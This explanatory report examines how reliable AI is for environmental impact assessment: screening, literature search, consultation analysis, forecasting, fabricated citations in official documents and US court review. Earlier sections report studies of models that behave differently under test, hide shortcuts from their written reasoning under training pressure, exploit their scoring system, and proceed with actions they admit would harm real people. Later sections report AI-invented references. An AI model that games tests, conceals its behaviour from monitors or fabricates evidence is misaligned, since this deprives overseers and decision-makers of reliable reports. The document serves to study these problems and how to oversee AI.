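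Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in practice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Models' behavior seems to depend on what they infer the tester wants, and that inference can be wrong.

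Experts can disagree about what a good result means even when they have far more access than a planning authority would. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in later versions of the AISI exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as only one method, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

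For impact assessment, the size of the problem depends on the kind of AI. The findings concern language models, mostly ones working through long tasks as agents. There is no reason to think that software labelling photographs of geese can tell a test image from a real one and change its answer. Records from ordinary casework, such as noise forecasts later checked against meter readings, are also less exposed to this problem than scores from special trials.

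### What a written rationale is worth

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An officer might reasonably ask a consultant for this text to see how the model reached its result, but it is evidence about the result only to the extent that the model used the written reasoning to produce it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning diverge from its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

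For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the reasoning would have left about 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would think the model had become much more honest. In a comparable run without the same pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google did not use this run for any released model.

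The reasons a model writes down may also be bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If a planning officer asked such a model whether it had followed the rules, it could state the rules correctly but reveal little about what it had done.

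Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A short, tidy rationale may therefore leave out most of the model's reasoning.

A rationale can still be useful. If the noise model's reasoning mentions six turbines, the officer has found the error, even if the text leaves out other things. An admission of a problem is more informative than a statement that everything is fine, because the text can include that statement whether or not it is true. A calculation that someone else can rerun is better than either, because they can check it without relying on the model's account of itself.

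### How a weaker judge can still do well

People who know less than an AI may still be able to judge it if something else points them to the right evidence. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI would gain by exposing the other's errors, and the researchers hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. Their proposal deliberately sets up the exchange between experts that Goldman described, so that a novice can learn from it.

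Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. Two AI debaters that could read the story each argued for a different answer, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and using the one another model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate, which is encouraging given Wen and colleagues' finding that a single persuasive AI misled people.

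The checked quotations probably matter a great deal, because they gave the judges evidence that a non-expert could rely on, like the rows in the turbine table. In an earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people did no better with one argument for each side than with no arguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate worked better than advice from a single AI that argued for a randomly chosen side. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, including mathematics, this second comparison gave mixed results.

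A debate over the noise chapter could work well, because the opposing AI would have a strong incentive to point out that the table has six rows, and the officer could check. A debate over how many geese will avoid the turbines would be harder to judge, since no document contains the answer. Two debaters built on the same model may also overlook the same problems.

An AI can also write critiques without a debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find faults in AI-written computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring errors, and it caught more faults than paid human reviewers did. But it also reported faults that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many faults as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Code suits this method because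 a programmer can often run it to check whether a reported fault is real.

Debates and critiques still rely on what an AI writes, but some tools let people look for evidence in a model's internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, their success was not due to reading internal activity alone. They also knew that there was something to find.

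Like the fourth team, a planning authority using a commercial AI could not examine the model's internals itself. It would have to rely on a report from the company or an outside auditor. The dispute over Mythos 5.2's audit shows that such a report may reveal that a model's awareness of being tested mattered, but not how.

AI judges are much less useful when the dispute is about the quality of an argument. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 26. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. These models were stronger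 than their predecessors in many other ways, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with general ability.

The experts' choices also might not always identify the better argument. If a second group of experts agreed with the first only three times in four, even an excellent judge would be unlikely to score 100%. An AI reviewer is more likely to be useful for finding the six missing turbines.

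## How accurate is AI on impact assessment tasks?

People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still check how often the expert has been right. For AI in impact assessment, the evidence for such a check is patchy. Researchers have tested language models on screening, searching the literature, answering questions about past reports and sorting public comments. They have rarely tested how well AI predicts a project's effects, although prediction is the main purpose of an assessment.

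### Screening

Cilliers, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening*, built a screening tool from ChatGPT 4.0 and tested it on 20 South African projects from 2018 and 2019. South African law lists the activities that require an assessment, such as clearing a hectare or more of indigenous vegetation. The researchers gave the tool two of these lists and a summary of each project, and asked which activities the project triggered. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the project's final EIA report, which assumes that the original screening was right. They tested three versions of the tool, each with more detailed instructions than the last.

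| Version | Activities found, of 87 | Projects with no activity missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46 (53%) | 6 |
| Second | 51 (59%) | 7 |
| Third | 67 (77%) | 9 |

Cilliers and colleagues put the third version's score at about 79%, but their case-by-case results add up to 77%.

The last column matters more than the percentages, because in South Africa each activity needs its own authorisation. A project that goes ahead without one of these authorisations may be illegal, which can lead to delays and criminal penalties. If a tool finds each activity 77% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all four activities of a typical project only 35% of the time (0.77⁴). For a project with nine activities, the figure is about 10%. To have a 90% chance of finding all nine, the tool would have to find each activity about 98.8% of the time.

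Activities on the second list require a full EIA, while those on the first need only a basic assessment. For one wind farm, the third version missed the only activity from the second list, although both earlier versions had found it. Unless it also wrongly flagged another activity from that list, its output would have led to a basic assessment instead of a full EIA.

The score does not account for false alarms. In 11 of the 20 cases, the third version named activities that were not in the application. In one of these, a person seemed to have overlooked the activity, but the researchers found that the transformer oil involved did not count as a dangerous good at the time. In the other ten, the tool had made assumptions about the project, some of them wrong, such as the length of a sewage pipe. An authority might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one activity.

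The researchers revised the instructions after seeing the tool's mistakes, then tested it again on the same 20 projects. For example, they added a line about hatcheries, though the sample contains only one, so the tool would probably do worse on new projects. However, it saw only a summary of each project, whereas practitioners usually have technical reports as well. The researchers stopped revising the instructions when they judged that further improvement would take longer than screening by hand.

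### Searching the literature

*Using an Artificial intelligence chatbot to critically review the scientific literature* (Bond et al., 2024) describes an early experiment that is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, the team asked ChatGPT 4.0 what problems AI raises in EIA, and submitted a paper based on its 12 answers three and a half days after starting. ChatGPT invented references at the time, so the team looked for evidence with Elicit, an AI tool that finds research papers. AI-invented references later appeared in official documents.

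The papers Elicit found were real but often unsuitable. When the team asked for evidence that over-reliance on AI is a problem in EIA, Elicit summarised four papers as suggesting that it is. None of them linked AI with EIA, and one was about the paradox of using an energy-intensive technology to fight environmental damage.

The team therefore devised a checking protocol with four steps:

1. Put the question to Elicit.
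2. Search Elicit by keyword.
3. Use the same keywords in the academic databases Scopus or Google Scholar.
4. Search freely, recording which terms and which database produced the evidence.

Bond and colleagues counted a claim as passing once somebody found a credible source for it, and all 12 claims passed. But a search that stops at the first supporting source will confirm almost any claim that someone has published. The journal's reviewers objected that nobody had looked for counter-evidence, and the researchers agreed. The study gives no error rate for ChatGPT, but it reports that finding evidence took more human effort than using the AI tools. One reviewer also asked whether people were holding AI to a stricter standard than they hold developers, who already put plenty of nonsense into EIAs.

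### Answering questions about past reports

Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,590 questions about nine American environmental impact statements, the longest nearly 900 pages, for *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*. Most of the team work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is developing PermitAI. They tested five models on the questions under four conditions: with no document, with the whole document, with three passages retrieved by software, and with the passage that contained the answer.

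| Model | No document | Whole document | Retrieved passages | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 66% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63% | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66% | 60% | 74% | 73% |

Three of the models did worse with the whole document than with no document. This may be partly because some documents were too long for GPT-4 and Claude, so the researchers had to cut them. The scores without any document may also be inflated by guessing, since about half of the questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing would get about half of those right.

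GPT-4 wrote the questions and the reference answers, and did most of the marking of the open questions. Human experts checked a sample of 100 entries and accepted 93 of the reference answers, but they were unanimous on only 71 entries. If about 7% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model would lose several points.

Nobody measured whether the errors would have affected a decision. A question about why an agency rejected an alternative, which could matter in court, counts the same as one about whether a definition covers biological studies. The 11 problem-solving questions, such as listing the aquatic species likely to live within 50 miles of a project, are too few for a reliable score. The study also gives no score for human experts answering the same questions.

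Retrieval improved the results of all five models, which is a reason to build well-organised collections of past assessments. The laboratory has since published NEPATEC, a large collection of text from American environmental reviews, and Denmark's EA Hub collects the country's environmental assessments.

### Sorting letters from the public

The largest tests concern public consultations. Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and the tool then marks which themes appear in each response. The Department for Transport has a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), built with the Alan Turing Institute.

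Evaluators of both tools use the F1 score, which combines recall (R, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found) and precision (P, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted). The formula is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a letter about the wind farm mentions geese, noise and traffic, and the tool marks only geese and noise. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.8.

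*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson et al., 2025) describes a test of the AI tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool used GPT-4, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025) covers a tool that used Google's Gemini models. In all three cases, the organisation that built the tool also evaluated it.

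| Tool and material | Did reviewers start from the AI's answer? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, 11 test questions | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, 7 questions from live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

CAT scored much higher when the reviewers started from its answers. The questions also differed, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, the lower score is the safer guide to how well the tool performs by itself.

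The Incubator for AI's main finding is that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. Reviewers left the tool's answer unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. The design of the test makes this result likely even if the tool's answers are mediocre, because two people who edit the same draft usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft. If each independently leaves 73% of the draft unchanged, only 53% will be unchanged in both versions (0.73²), and they will agree on the rest only if they happen to make the same changes.

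The results also depended heavily on the circumstances. For responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI does not explain the increase.

Consult's errors hardly affected the order of the themes. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by half a place on average when reviewers corrected its output, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. That is accurate enough for officials who mainly want to know which concerns are most common.

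An environmental authority often needs to find a point that only one letter raises, such as a goose roost. Missing that letter among 3,000 would barely change the average score or the ranking. CAT looks for rare points as well as common themes. In live use, reviewers kept 92% of its rare points, but they had started from the tool's own list and read only a random sample of responses, so they could have missed the same points the tool did. A random sample of 200 of the 3,000 letters would have a less than 7% chance of including the one about the roost.

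People working without AI can also miss the letter. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100–200 responses, and in very large consultations officials sometimes analyse only a sample. CAT processes every response. In the test without anchoring, it found 75% of the themes people had found, but half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human list. Some of those may have been invented, and others may have been real points people had missed.

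The department had hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to flag doubtful classifications, but the model assigned a probability close to 1 to every classification the team tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

### What old scores can still show

None of these scores comes from a model released in 2026, and AI can improve a lot in a year. The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would mean that they did equally well.

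| Season | AI team's score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The mid-2025 result on AI forecasting was badly out of date within a year. The screening and question-answering studies used even older models, so their percentages are very weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

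Better models will not remove every kind of error. A newer model would probably be better at matching a project description to a legal threshold. But it still couldn't determine the length of a sewage pipe that the developer forgot to mention, although it might be more likely to request the information. Its correct answers would also be marked wrong wherever the answer key is wrong, and it couldn't match both reviewers' judgments when they disagree.

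The old studies are most useful as designs for new tests. An authority could run a current model on 20 of its own past screening decisions in a few days, and would learn more from the results than from the South African figure.

### Predictions that nobody checks

The impact assessment practitioners Fitzgerald and Taylor complain that assessors rarely compare their forecasts with what happened, so neither people nor AI systems have much of a track record.

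The few audits of human predictions have found poor accuracy. In 1991 Ralf Buckley calculated that testable, quantified predictions in Australian impact statements were 44% accurate on average. Accuracy was lower where the impact turned out worse than predicted. The Brazilian dam assessments mentioned earlier also predicted too small an impact, underestimating the flooded areas.

In a 2012 study closer to the goose forecast, Miguel Ferrer and colleagues compared the bird risks predicted in pre-construction assessments with the deaths later recorded at 20 wind farms in southern Spain. They found no relationship between the overall risk predictions and the deaths. For griffon vultures and kestrels, the number of birds crossing a site was weakly related to the number killed. An AI that predicted deaths no better than these assessments would be no worse than the usual practice, but it would be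 useless for choosing between sites.

These audits are old, and they cover only predictions precise enough to test, which excludes statements like "some disturbance to wintering birds is possible" that no outcome could contradict. Forecasts can also fail because the developer built something different, or because mitigation worked better or worse than planned.

Past impact assessment reports contain predictions but seldom outcomes, so a model trained on them would learn to predict what consultants predict. If consultants usually underestimate flooding, the model would too, and it would still score very well on any test that used their forecasts as the correct answers. To learn the actual effects of projects, it would need monitoring data matched to the original forecasts.

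### What forecasting contests can tell an authority

Forecasting contests avoid this difficulty because somebody checks the answer to each question on a fixed date. In summer 2026, the professionals beat the AI team by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not prove that they are equal, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on a different set of questions and reaches a similar conclusion.

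The contests are good evidence that AI can weigh public information to estimate sensible probabilities. That could help with parts of an assessment, such as predicting whether a planned road will open on time or how electricity demand will change over the next year. But an authority would have to choose its system carefully. The Metaculus team consisted of the ten best systems, and a team of all 274 scored far worse, at −12.1. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

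One way a forecast about the wind farm differs from most contest questions is in the information available. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that for some ForecastBench questions the forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the price. No prediction market covers the geese at one reserve, and the relevant facts may be in an ecologist's notebook.

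An impact forecast is also conditional. The authority wants to know how many geese will winter at the reserve if it approves the turbines, and how many if it refuses. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among AI's remaining challenges.

Predictions in impact assessments also take longer to check. The 99 questions on which the professionals and the AI systems competed in spring 2026 all resolved within five months. An authority that approved four wind farms a year and monitored each for three years would need about 28 years to collect 100 results. By then, developers would have replaced the AI system many times. Authorities could get results sooner by pooling their monitoring data, or by testing a current model on existing projects, provided that the outcomes were not in its training data. Even then, accurate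 predictions of deaths in the first three years would be weak evidence that the model can predict whether the geese will still use the reserve after 25 years.

### Values and local knowledge

Judgements of significance cannot be scored for accuracy until someone decides whose values count. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models' answers to environmental survey questions with those of people in Germany. Many of the models gave greener answers than the average respondent. Their answers also shifted towards whatever political views the user expressed.

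If a model with greener views than the average German helps to decide whether 40 dead geese a year are significant, it may apply a standard that neither the law nor the authority chose, even though holding such views is not an error. The shifts are more worrying, because two consultants could describe the same case and get different answers. Kunkel and colleagues tested political views and not commercial interests, so we do not yet know whether a model would shift its answers in a similar way for a user who works for the developer.

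Much local and Indigenous knowledge is not in any document that a model could learn from or search. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission voted to ban the bowhead whale hunt of Alaska's Iñupiat and Yupik communities, after scientists estimated that only one or two thousand whales remained. Hunters replied that many whales travelled under the ice, where people counting from the edge could not see them. Later surveys with underwater microphones supported the hunters, and scientists raised their estimate to several times the original figure. A language model working from the scientific reports of 1977 would have repeated the low estimate and cited those reports as evidence.

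None of the accuracy tests described here would have revealed such a failure, because their correct answers came from EIA reports, passages in impact statements or comments that people had already submitted. A system with no information about the whales under the ice could have scored 100%. Adding local knowledge to a database is not always the right solution, because some communities have good reasons to keep the locations of sacred sites or hunting grounds private.

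Residents can use consultations to supply information that the documents lack, provided that the software analyses their letters as accurately as everyone else's. The Department for Transport found no evidence that CAT was systematically less accurate for any demographic group it could analyse. But it recruited participants through an online research platform, and only 11 respondents were aged 70 or over, too few to analyse. The result therefore does not cover elderly farmers, who may be the only people who remember where the geese went in the last very hard winter.

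## What happens when AI-written evidence in an official document proves false?

On 19 August 2026, a federal court in Washington, DC, dealt with suspected AI-generated evidence in Hennepin County v. HHS. The case was about preventing teenage pregnancy, but American courts apply the same legal test to environmental assessments.

### Seven citations in two funding notices

Since 2010 the US Congress has paid for local programmes that reduce teenage pregnancy. It provided $101 million for 2026. About three-quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new ones.

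On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants now had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled 53 of its 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

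Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued. On 4 July, 11 days after the notices came out, a legal assistant on their side tried to find the seven articles that HHS had cited. The assistant pasted each citation into Google, then checked the journals' contents pages, the authors' publication lists and research databases. A lawyer's sworn account of the search accompanies Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

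| Article as HHS cited it | What the assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall, on causes of unintended pregnancy | No such article. HHS gave pages 1–8 of an issue whose print articles start at page 388 |
| Klaus, on abstinence among at-risk youth | No such article on the website of the institute named as publisher |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" | Not in that journal. The pair had published a similar title elsewhere, about perceived infertility among young adults |
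| Manhart, on sexual partners "Among Adolescents" | Not in that journal. A real article with almost the same title is about "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds" |
| Sinai, on fertility-awareness methods | Not in that journal. A similar article elsewhere reviews how well such methods work |
| O'Donnell, on defining health promotion | Found as cited |
| Hebert-Beirne, on teaching pelvic health in schools | Found as cited |

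The Manhart citation is probably the most misleading of the seven. A few changed words in the title made a study of adults look like a study of adolescents, and HHS cited it in a passage about adolescents' decisions. A reviewer who checked only that Manhart was a real researcher in this field would have found nothing wrong.

Five of the six articles in the Tier 1 notice failed the check, compared with two of the four in the Tier 2 notice, so the notice for proven programmes had the worse evidence. If anyone at HHS had looked up one Tier 1 article at random, they would have had a five-in-six chance of finding a problem. If they had looked up any two, they would have found at least one.

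### What the judge decided, and why

Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy while the lawsuit continues. His 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) discusses the citations in one short passage. Cooper found it remarkable that HHS had cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

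Nobody has proved that HHS used AI. Cooper did not find that it had, and the plaintiffs argued only that this was reasonable to infer from the errors. HHS defended the policy's merits in *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) but did not address the citations, saying that a full discussion was impossible in an emergency hearing. The inference is strong because language models typically make this kind of error, naming real authors but getting the titles slightly wrong and listing the wrong journals. However, somebody could also have copied the references from another careless document.

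The ruling did not depend on the answer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignores an important part of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
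- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

An invented study is no evidence, whether a person or a machine invented it.

Cooper concluded that the policy would probably fail for several reasons. HHS had banned material that "normalizes" teenage sex without saying what that meant, so applicants could not know how to comply. It required abstinence teaching for everyone, although the only evidence before the court was that such teaching does not generally work. It gave no reason for making every experimental programme focus on body literacy. It had also made drastic changes to the programme, such as cutting Tier 1 grants from five years to two, without acknowledging or explaining them.

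The plaintiffs also argued that the policy broke the law that funds the programme, and Cooper thought parts of this argument looked strong. Tier 1 money is for repeating programmes that have already worked, but no body-literacy programme has ever existed. The arbitrary-and-capricious claim was stronger and was enough for an injunction, so he left the statutory questions undecided.

Cooper would very probably have granted the injunction even without the false citations, which weakened one part of an already weak case. Replacing them with the real articles they resemble would not have helped HHS, because a study of adults and a review of contraceptive methods do not show that body literacy changes teenagers' behaviour. Five good studies that did show this would have made the case for body literacy much stronger, but the undefined terms, the abstinence requirement and the unexplained changes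 would have remained. HHS had also admitted in the Tier 1 notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy.

Some press accounts gave the apparently nonexistent studies a larger role in the ruling. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) begins with them, as though they were the reason for the decision. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a judge "found" that HHS had built its policy on them. Cooper was more cautious, and noted that conclusions reached so quickly, without the agency's full records, were tentative. Crosscheck also points out that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. This is a useful warning for anyone reviewing an assessment, because a language model can supply a reference for a claim that has no support.

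The plaintiffs won only part of what they wanted. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling, but did not restore the cancelled grants because it was unclear whether his court or another had the power to do so. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September 2026, shows a further dispute over whether HHS must hold the money back, but no appeal or final ruling.

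### Three other documents

In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that some of the report's sources did not exist. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works their supposed authors had never written. In April 2026 South Africa published a draft national policy on AI, and journalists at News24 found that it also cited articles that did not exist.

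| Document | What was false | Time until discovery | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | At least seven studies | One week | The White House replaced the references and kept the report |
| Deloitte review | Academic references and a quotation from a court judgment | About seven weeks | Deloitte corrected it and refunded part of its fee; the recommendations did not change |
| South African draft policy | At least six references | About two weeks | The minister withdrew it |
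| HHS funding notices | Two studies invented, three cited to the wrong journal | 11 days | A court suspended the policy |

The evidence of AI use also differs between cases. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o system. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said that unverified AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation. The White House attributed the MAHA errors to formatting, although The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web links.

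People outside the responsible organisations found the errors in all four documents, and only after publication. A quick spot check by the organisations would not always have caught them. According to HealthDay, the first version of the MAHA report had 522 footnotes, at least 21 of which led to dead pages. If seven of the 522 cited invented studies, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have had about a 24% chance of finding any of the seven.

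These four cases cannot show how common the problem is, because we hear only about documents in which somebody found an error. They also involve the kind of falsehood that is easiest to prove. A reader can confirm in minutes that a journal never published an article, but may need an expert and several days to show that a real article does not support a claim. Official documents probably contain many more errors of this second kind, whether or not AI was used to write them.

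HHS said that the substance of the MAHA report was unchanged, and the Australian government said the same of Deloitte's review. A conclusion can stay the same after its sources prove false either because other good evidence supports it or because the writers never relied on those sources. Rudge suspected the second in Deloitte's case, because the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. He reasoned that if a claim had been based on a particular piece of evidence, there would have been a particular source to restore.

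Officials are supposed to use the evidence in an impact assessment to decide what the effects will be. If the consultants had already decided that the geese would be fine and then asked a chatbot for citations, that would be more worrying than a single bad reference, because removing the false citations would leave the conclusion unchanged and still unsupported.

The South African draft was withdrawn, unlike the MAHA report, even though its main proposals, such as new bodies to oversee AI, were political choices that no journal article could prove or disprove. A draft is easy to withdraw, and unchecked AI output was awkward in a policy on the responsible use of AI. Whether a document is withdrawn seems to depend less on how much of it is false than on who can withdraw it and what they would lose by doing so.

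### How American courts review an environmental assessment

A project's opponents need to show more than an error in the assessment. NEPA, the American law on environmental assessment, requires federal agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental consequences before they act, by gathering relevant information, considering alternatives and explaining the likely effects. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

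NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test, as the plaintiffs did against HHS. An agency's bad evidence can be enough for them to win. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected parts of the assessment for a railway in Montana, partly because the agency had relied on wildlife surveys about ten years old. The agency had also planned to collect some of the missing baseline information after approving the line, too late to inform the decision.

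In May 2025, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had found that the railway's impact assessment, though more than 3,600 pages long, did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to give agencies substantial deference, upholding their choices about the scope and detail of an assessment if those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness.

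The Supreme Court also said that a flaw in an assessment does not necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better analysis. The challengers may therefore prove that part of an assessment was wrong and still fail to stop the railway.

### Would an AI-written assessment survive?

No court appears to have ruled on a challenge arguing that an environmental assessment is invalid because AI wrote some of it. Any prediction of how a court would rule has to rest on the general rules and on cases like Hennepin County.

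Those rules do not forbid agencies from using AI. Amendments to NEPA in 2023 require agencies to ensure the "professional integrity" of their analysis and to use reliable data. They also let a developer prepare the assessment under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for its contents. An agency therefore could not defend an invented study by blaming the developer's consultant or the consultant's software.

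Deference would not help an agency much with the invented study itself. Judges defer to agencies on matters of judgement and expertise, such as which model of bird collisions to use. Whether a journal published an article in 2019 is a question of fact that a judge can check as easily as an agency can. The harder issue is whether the error matters, since the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to consider whether a mistake did any harm.

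Suppose a US federal agency had approved the wind farm, and the report cited a non-existent study for the claim that geese do not feed within 400 metres of turbines.

- If three real studies support the same claim, a court would probably treat the false citation as harmless.
- If the false study is the only source for the 400 metres, and the consultants used that distance to calculate how much feeding ground the geese would lose, the calculation has no basis. A court could well find the assessment arbitrary. Under Seven County, it would then consider whether a correct figure might have led the agency to refuse permission, and if not, it might leave the approval in place while the agency repaired the analysis.
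- If the agency had said that it approved the project because the geese would lose so little ground, the approval itself would be in danger.

An AI prediction is harder to challenge in court when nobody can trace it to a false source. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of its field. A court would usually uphold a forecast of 40 goose deaths a year if the agency had set out its method and assumptions, even if another model predicted 70. The court would be less likely to uphold it if the agency could not explain how the software had reached its figure, because courts require a reasonable explanation as well as a reasonable result.

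There is a good argument that judges should not defer at all to an AI output that no official has examined. Judges defer to an agency because of its expertise, and staff who paste in a forecast without reading it have not applied any expertise to it. This is hard to prove, because American courts normally presume that officials did their job properly and rarely let challengers question them about how they reached a decision. The finished text will not settle whether anyone examined the output either. A false citation may therefore be most useful to challengers as a sign that nobody checked the rest, even if the citation itself was harmless.

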